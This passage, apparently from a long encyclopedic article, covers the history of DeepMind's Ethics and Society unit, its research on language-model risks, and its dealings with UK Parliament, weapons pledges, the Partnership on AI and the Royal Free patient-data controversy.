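| Misinformation | A model gives false medical or legal advice |
| Malicious uses | Someone uses a model for fraud or cheap propaganda |
| Human-computer interaction | People trust a model too much because it seems human |
| Automation, access and environment | A model displaces creative workers or uses large amounts of energy |

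For each risk, Weidinger and her colleagues explained how the harm would occur, what evidence there was for it and what might reduce it. They also warned that reducing one risk can make another worse. For instance, a filter that removes toxic language may also remove harmless text by or about minorities, and the model then serves those groups less well. The list's main limitation is that it does not rank the risks, so a developer with a fixed budget could not tell from it where to start.

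The 2021 paper nevertheless proved useful. In 2022 DeepMind researchers drew on work of this kind when they wrote rules that forbade Sparrow, an experimental chatbot, to make threats or pretend to be human. In 2023 Weidinger and others argued that developers should test how people use a model and how it affects society, as well as what it can produce. Google DeepMind (2024) still listed the 2021 paper among its recent research on responsibility, alongside a much longer study of AI assistants that Gabriel led.

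The researchers signed these papers as employees of DeepMind, so it is hard to say exactly which ones belong to the Ethics and Society unit. An undated Social Science Research Council profile of William Isaac lists him on the company's "Ethics and Society Team", which connects *Decolonial AI* with the unit, though Mohamed was a machine learning researcher. Legassick signed the study of language models along with members of DeepMind's technical safety and language teams, and by then the work had become too broad for a separate unit.

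### Whom the unit served

Critics questioned the unit's independence from the first week. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics expected it to be an important source of knowledge, but thought a unit inside DeepMind could not have the independence "essential for building public confidence". Silicon Republic reported that Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch saw a conflict in a company paying for ethics research on technology it hoped to profit from. Quartz noted that nothing suggested the unit would examine DeepMind's own work.

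Suleyman had predicted that people would ask, "Isn't this just in-housing", and said that he shared the usual concerns. The company's safeguards against this were outside Fellows, open publication and disclosure of funding. The papers are good evidence that researchers had real freedom to publish. Isaac and Mohamed accused their own industry of exploitation, and Weidinger's team listed the dangers of a product that DeepMind was building at the time.

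Its record on disclosure is more mixed. DeepMind's *We want AI to benefit the world*, a later account of its ethics work, mentions unrestricted grants to "several universities" without naming them or giving the amounts. According to InfluenceWatch, a partisan site that tracks the funding of advocacy groups, DeepMind funded the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry. AI Now has since stopped taking money from companies whose products it studies. This change suggests that unrestricted grants and disclosure were not enough to settle doubts about funders' influence, even for a recipient, though AI Now says that no past or present funder has dictated its findings.

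None of the safeguards addressed Quartz's objection. A company can publish excellent research on bias or language models and still ignore it when deciding what to release, and nobody in the unit had any publicly known power to prevent that. The unit therefore probably helped DeepMind's reputation more than it restrained the company. Its research still had value, since other laboratories and critics could use it too.

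### From research unit to internal review

DeepMind never announced that it had closed the unit. DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019) still introduced Harding as co-lead on 3 September 2019, a few weeks after Suleyman went on leave. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *DeepMind Ethics & Society group* (2022), an entry in a directory of technology projects, links to a copy of the unit's web page archived on 1 August 2019. The page's address puts the unit under Applied, Suleyman's division, so the unit may have lost its main backer when he left.

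The directory now marks the project as "put to rest". Its entry, added in February 2022, describes the unit using the headline from DeepMind's general page on safety and ethics. The company had most likely merged the unit's page into that one by then, although a team kept the unit's name for a while. In 2022 the company was also recruiting an intern for an "Ethics Research Team" (DeepMind's *Ethics Research Intern*).

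The team's work had also changed. DeepMind's undated job advertisement *Bioethicist, Ethics and Society* described the team as responsible for considering the "downstream implications of our work" across the organisation. The bioethicist would join the life sciences projects, assess their risks and recommend safeguards. Quartz had found this scrutiny of DeepMind's own work missing in 2017. The team still had no stated veto, and outsiders could see less of its work because advice to project teams is not normally published in journals.

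In September 2022, *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release* (Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) explained how DeepMind had weighed the ethics of releasing AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. It credited a set of company-wide Operating Principles with helping to shape the release. Sasha Brown, a co-author, had also worked on the study of language models.

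After the 2023 merger, the review work passed to a Responsibility and Safety Council, which judges projects against Google's AI principles. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, deals with extreme risks from future systems. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* lists ethics and governance among the subjects of its specialist teams, alongside technical safety, security and public engagement.

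## Dealings with government, regulators and civil society in the public record

Verity Harding became DeepMind's first global head of public policy in 2016 and also co-led its Ethics and Society unit. She had advised Nick Clegg, mainly on national security, when he was Britain's deputy prime minister, and had then run Google's security policy in Europe, dealing with online extremism and encryption. She founded DeepMind's Policy and Partnerships team, according to *Verity Harding*, an undated profile from Jesus College, Cambridge. By 2022 she was on secondment to Cambridge, studying how societies had governed earlier technologies.

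Accounts differ on what else Verity Harding founded. The University of Cambridge credits her with co-founding the Ethics and Society unit and the Partnership on AI, while the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Verity Harding* adds DeepMind's policy and "socio-technical" teams. People often write such biographies themselves, but Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, who helped found the Partnership, also wrote that she played "a vital role in the creation and launch" of the Partnership. His tribute appears on Harding's own website.

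Hassabis and Suleyman met two parliamentary committees at DeepMind's offices. Joe Ledsam, a clinical research scientist, joined them for the second visit. Neither committee's note of its visit mentions Harding, so her role in what DeepMind told Parliament is unknown.

### What DeepMind told Parliament

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee opened the first inquiry in March 2016. Its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), drew on written evidence from DeepMind and included a note of a visit three MPs made to the company on 6 June. Much of the visit covered games and DeepMind's health work. The company also told the MPs that it was discussing ethical standards and best practices with other AI developers. Those talks became public three months later as the Partnership on AI. DeepMind also spoke of "safe exploration", which means letting a system learn by trial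 and error within set limits.

DeepMind said in its written evidence that AlphaGo could not "for the moment do anything besides play Go". It also mentioned its ethics board, which the MPs cited as an example of a company setting up its own ethical framework. The MPs complained that nobody seemed to be sharing lessons between the company, industry and European schemes, and they recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence with members from law, philosophy, industry, campaign groups and the public.

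Eight members of the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence visited DeepMind on 13 September 2017. The committee's report, *AI in the UK* (2018), includes a two-page note of the meeting. DeepMind told the peers that nobody could fully comprehend what AI systems might become capable of. It also worried that governments would regulate too early and hold back research. The two sides discussed a kite mark, a British label for products that meet an agreed standard, as a possible first step towards industry-led regulation. DeepMind said it would set up an internal ethics unit within the next year, and launched it 20 days later.

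In its written evidence to the Lords, DeepMind agreed that the NHS should receive something when companies used patient data to develop AI, but added that "there are many ways to recognise and return value". The Royal Free, for instance, got five years' free use of Streams. DeepMind also said that the NHS could not spare the resources to explore AI fully, which left clinicians ill-equipped to use it.

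The two committees' conclusions overlapped with DeepMind's views on some subjects more than others:

| Subject | DeepMind | Commons committee | Lords committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Feared premature rules | Too soon for rules covering the whole sector | No AI-specific regulation for now; existing regulators should act |
| Standards | Talks between companies; discussed a kite mark | A standing commission to draw up principles | A shared code of five principles; a voluntary scheme to tell consumers when AI makes important decisions |
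| NHS data | The NHS should benefit, though not necessarily in cash | Welcomed a planned Council of Data Ethics | A national framework for sharing data and recouping its value |
| Autonomous weapons | A ban by treaty | No recommendation | Bring Britain's definition into line with other countries' |

The closest match is on regulation, but it is weak evidence that DeepMind persuaded anyone. The trade body techUK gave the Commons committee much the same warning about stifling innovation as DeepMind, and the Lords committee considered about 225 written submissions. The peers also asked the government and the competition regulator to review how large technology companies were gathering and possibly monopolising data, a recommendation Google is very unlikely to have wanted.

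Parliamentary papers of this kind reliably record what DeepMind chose to say, when, and to whom. They leave out conversations with ministers and officials, which may have mattered more, and rarely explain why a committee preferred one witness to another. A committee's recommendations are only advice to the government. When the Lords debated the report, the committee's chairman, Lord Clement-Jones, called the government's response "a mixed scorecard", according to Hansard's transcript, *Monday 19th November 2018*.

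### Autonomous weapons

DeepMind took its firmest public position on weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty against such weapons, reports that Hassabis, Suleyman and twenty of their staff signed an open letter about them in 2015. It also quotes a 2016 submission to a British parliamentary committee, almost certainly the evidence to the Commons inquiry, in which DeepMind supported an international ban on systems that use lethal force "without meaningful human control".

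DeepMind's evidence to the Commons committee called for a ban on autonomous weapons. The committee left out that call and quoted a milder passage about the "possible future role" of AI in such weapons. The British government opposed a ban and argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. In August 2017, Suleyman joined more than 100 technology leaders in writing to the United Nations to ask for a ban, IBTimes UK reported. The government still opposed one when the Lords committee published its report in April 2018.

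The peers concentrated on how Britain's Ministry of Defence defined autonomous weapons. The ministry counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could understand "higher-level intent and direction", a test that perhaps no existing machine could pass. A government using that definition can say that it has no plans for autonomous weapons while developing ones that most other countries would call autonomous. DeepMind's wording avoided this problem because it depended on whether a person was in control, regardless of what the machine could understand. The Lords committee recommended changing the ministry's definition in the same direction, though it relied mainly on the roboticist Noel Sharkey. According to Hansard, Clement-Jones told the House that the ministry was still defending a distinction "which no other country shares".

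In July 2018 DeepMind's founders and leading researchers signed a pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies. Defense One's *Google DeepMind Researchers Join Pledge Not to Work in Lethal AI* (2018) reported more than 2,400 signatories from over 160 companies. Unlike the earlier letters, the pledge bound its signatories as well as appealing to governments. They promised to "neither participate in nor support the development" of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the text reproduced by DV Hardware. Google DeepMind still listed such pledges among its public commitments in 2024.

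The pledge was narrow and had no means of enforcement. It did not cover intelligence analysis, cyber defence or weapons that a person controls, so signatories could still do a good deal of military work. Hassabis relied on roughly this distinction when he defended Google's new AI principles in February 2025. He told Axios, in *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), that companies like Google were "duty bound" to help democracies where they could, and suggested defence against cyber and biological attacks. He said he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, but noted that some countries were building them.

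### The Partnership on AI and the OECD

The Partnership on AI was DeepMind's most organised attempt to work with civil society. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced it in September 2016, and Apple joined in January 2017. Suleyman and Horvitz were its first co-chairs, and Jesus College, Cambridge lists Harding as the partnership's treasurer.

Suleyman had promised an equal split of board seats, under which the companies could not outvote everyone else. The first independent trustees came from organisations including the American Civil Liberties Union, the MacArthur Foundation and OpenAI. The split of seats was an imperfect guide to independence, however, because OpenAI, then a non-profit, set up a commercial arm in 2019 and took a billion dollars from Microsoft.

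Equal seats let campaigners and academics influence what the Partnership published, but not what its members built. The companies provided much of its money, and its guidance was voluntary. By 2023 its work included a report advising American courts against relying on risk-scoring software to decide whom to hold before trial, a public database of incidents in which AI had caused harm, and a code of practice for people who make or distribute AI-generated media. These are useful, and the court report criticised a use of AI that was already widespread, but none of them required DeepMind to change anything.

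Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It said it had seen no sign that membership had changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. DeepMind may never have expected that much of the Partnership. The Lords committee's note of the 2017 visit describes it as "an industry forum" for improving understanding of AI and establishing best practice, a more modest aim than sharing power with outsiders.

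Harding also worked with governments through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. In 2018 and 2019 she belonged to its network of AI experts, which, according to the University of Cambridge, developed the first AI principles agreed between governments. The OECD's members adopted them in May 2019, and the G20 group of large economies took them up soon afterwards. The principles, which are not legally binding, call for AI that respects human rights and democratic values, that people can understand and challenge, and that someone is accountable for. Harding was one of more than fifty experts, so her membership shows that DeepMind had a voice in the drafting, but not which words, if any, came from her.

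### Streams and the Royal Free

DeepMind's NHS work tested this outreach because it involved handling the public's data. In 2015, the company began working with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust on Streams, an app to detect acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can be fatal. The app, which contained no AI, checked patients' blood results against a formula the NHS already used and sent alerts to clinicians' phones. To test the app, the trust gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, most of whom had no kidney injury and had never heard of the arrangement.

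On 29 April 2016, New Scientist published an article by Hal Hodson revealing the scale of the transfer of patient data to DeepMind. MPs from the Commons committee visited the company less than six weeks later. The committee's note of the visit describes the kidney app and DeepMind's wish to learn what doctors and nurses needed. It does not mention patient data, although the main report mentions the press coverage.

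Julia Powles, a legal scholar, and Hodson argued against the deal in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (2017), mainly on grounds of consent. NHS staff can normally share a patient's records for that patient's direct care without asking, because patients would expect it. The trust and DeepMind relied on this rule. Powles and Hodson replied that it could not cover everyone who had been a patient at the hospital in the previous five years, since DeepMind had no part in caring for most of them. They also objected that the public had learned of the deal from a journalist.

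DeepMind and the Royal Free replied that the paper misrepresented how the NHS used technology. They said that hospitals throughout the country let outside suppliers process patient records under the same rules, and that the authors had not contacted either organisation before publishing. The first point is partly reasonable, because a doctor cannot know in advance who will arrive with failing kidneys, and a new blood test may be alarming only when compared with an old one. But this justifies holding the records once an app is in use, and the Royal Free had handed them over while DeepMind was still testing it.

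In July 2017 Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner and Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the hospital trust had broken the Data Protection Act, partly because it had not told patients enough about the use of their records in testing. She ruled against the trust rather than DeepMind because the trust legally controlled the data and DeepMind only processed it on the trust's instructions. Denham imposed no fine and let the work continue, but required the trust to establish a proper legal basis for it and to commission an audit. DeepMind also admitted fault, saying it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules, and had concentrated on building tools for clinicians when it should also have been answering to patients and the public.

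Doteveryone, a think tank, told the Lords committee that the case exposed public bodies' "lack of competence" in negotiating AI deals with companies, and their habit of giving valuable data away for nothing. The peers wrote that there must be "no repeat" of the controversy. DeepMind's mistake influenced policy on health data more than its evidence did, and the effect can be traced in the committee's recommendations. The peers described the case in a separate box and used it to argue for a national framework on sharing data.

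### The Independent Review Panel

In July 2016, DeepMind appointed an Independent Review Panel of nine unpaid members, chaired by the former MP Julian Huppert, and gave it a budget to commission investigations. In its first report, in July 2017, the panel found only minor weaknesses in the security of DeepMind's systems. It criticised the original agreement with the Royal Free as unclear and said the company should have involved the public sooner.

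Mallaby complains that the panel treated DeepMind unfairly. His complaint has some merit because DeepMind had volunteered for an inspection that few other NHS suppliers faced. Huppert himself told the Lords committee that nobody had looked very hard at some providers "whose standards are not very high".

In its second report, in June 2018, the panel explained its own reasons for being demanding. It was less concerned with how DeepMind's health team had behaved than with who owned the team. It asked what would prevent Alphabet from ordering DeepMind to break its promises, or new managers from dropping them, and it warned that a company in DeepMind's position could gain too much power over the NHS. These were fair questions to put to a subsidiary, and DeepMind's founders were privately trying to settle the same ones in their talks with Google.

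In November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google and that the panel would close. It said a panel designed for its British health work was unlikely to suit a global business. The company had promised in 2016 never to link patient data to Google accounts or services. It said this promise still held because the hospitals kept control of the records and would have to agree to any transfer. Powles called the move a betrayal of trust.

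Some peers thought that DeepMind had given them a different assurance. According to Hansard, Lord Hollick, who had been on the 2017 visit, told the House that members had heard there that Google had undertaken to keep the health business inside DeepMind and in London. He asked what the government thought of a transfer "in apparent contradiction to these undertakings". The committee's published note of the visit does not mention the undertaking, so the main evidence for it is Hollick's recollection, which he gave in front of colleagues who had also been on the visit.

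Google took over the hospital contracts in 2019 and announced in 2021 that it was retiring Streams. A former patient, Andrew Prismall, then sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of the 1.6 million people whose records the Royal Free had handed over. The High Court struck out his claim in May 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in December 2024. The judges held that the patients' circumstances varied too much for a single claim to cover them all, so no court has decided whether DeepMind misused any individual's records.
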